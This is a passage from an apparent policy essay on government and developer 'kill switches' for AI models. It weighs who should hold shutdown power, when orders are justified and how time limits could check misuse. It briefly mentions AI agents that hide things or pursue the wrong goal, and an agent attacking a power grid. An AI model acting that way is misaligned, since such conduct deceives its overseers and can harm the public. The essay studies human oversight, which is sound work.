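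The developer can pause the model, but it loses revenue if it does and doesn't bear all the harm if it waits. Suppose an alarm has a 10% chance of being real. Pausing the model for a day costs the developer $10 million. A real incident would cause $500 million in damage, of which the developer would pay $50 million. Waiting costs the developer $5 million on average, so it keeps the model running. For society, the expected damage is $50 million, so a pause is worthwhile unless customers also lose more than $40 million from it.

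A government official may have the opposite bias. If the pause would cost customers $200 million, it does more harm than good on average. But the official may order it anyway, because they would be blamed for a disaster and get little of the blame for thousands of late deliveries. Liability could make developers more careful, and compensation for unjustified shutdowns could do the same for governments, but the AI Kill Switch Act provides neither.

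ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that several parties should have shutdown switches. A developer that notices a serious problem in a competitor's system might need hours or days to persuade the right people to stop it, and a regulator currently has no infrastructure for stopping several companies at once. The group also suggests a possible international switch. A shared emergency contact line would solve much of the developer's problem without giving competitors the power to shut each other down, which they would have reasons to abuse.

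Several holders can also check one another. AIGA, for example, requires signatures from several regions before a fleet-wide shutdown. Suppose each of three holders would wrongly order a stop in 5% of false alarms and wrongly refuse one in 10% of real emergencies, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Wrongful stop in a false alarm | No stop in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 5% | 10% |
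| Any one of three can order a stop | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three holders to agree is better than having a single holder on both counts, but only if the holders judge independently. The three American officials in the AI Kill Switch Act serve the same president, and only one of them decides, so the bill is close to the single-holder case. A better trio might be Homeland Security, an independent technical body and a judge.

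### Safeguards against misuse

Lieu's bill settles only some of what Frazier and Klaassen found unclear. It names the official who would order a shutdown. It addresses what the order would stop with a list of actions that should be "proportionate" to the incident, which is at least an improvement on the June order. Its rule on when a shutdown is justified is poor, because a trivial act of concealment qualifies but a dangerous weakness found in a test may not.

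The fear of political misuse is plausible. Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court when the June order arrived. Rozenshtein notes that the Secretary of Defense celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. These facts don't prove that the government acted in bad faith, but a company in that position needs a way to show that its rivals' models pose the same danger, and a decision-maker who must consider that evidence.

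Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would at least have to point to an incident and defend the order in court. But with millions of people using a model, an official looking for a pretext could probably find an agent that had hidden something or pursued the wrong goal, possibly in the company's own incident reports. Requiring a minimum level of harm would make such pretexts harder to find and companies less afraid to report small failures.

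The government sends a shutdown order and the company's staff carry it out. The government has no connection of its own to the switch, so the critics' comparison with the Clipper Chip is not apt. To shut down a model, an attacker would have to break into the company or fool its staff with a forged order, so the rules should require staff to confirm each order through a known contact.

A few days before the June letter arrived, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a government power to block dangerous models. He wanted outside experts to assess the danger first, and he wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". An outside assessment takes time, which a government may not have if an agent is already attacking a power grid.

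Time limits could reconcile the two. The Secretary could order a stop alone, but the order would lapse after 24 hours unless the technical body confirmed the danger, and after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Similarly, an American judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days. Under the proposed limits, the June order would have needed an independent opinion by Saturday evening. If the experts had found only a minor weakness, Anthropic's customers would have lost the models for a day instead of about two and a half weeks.
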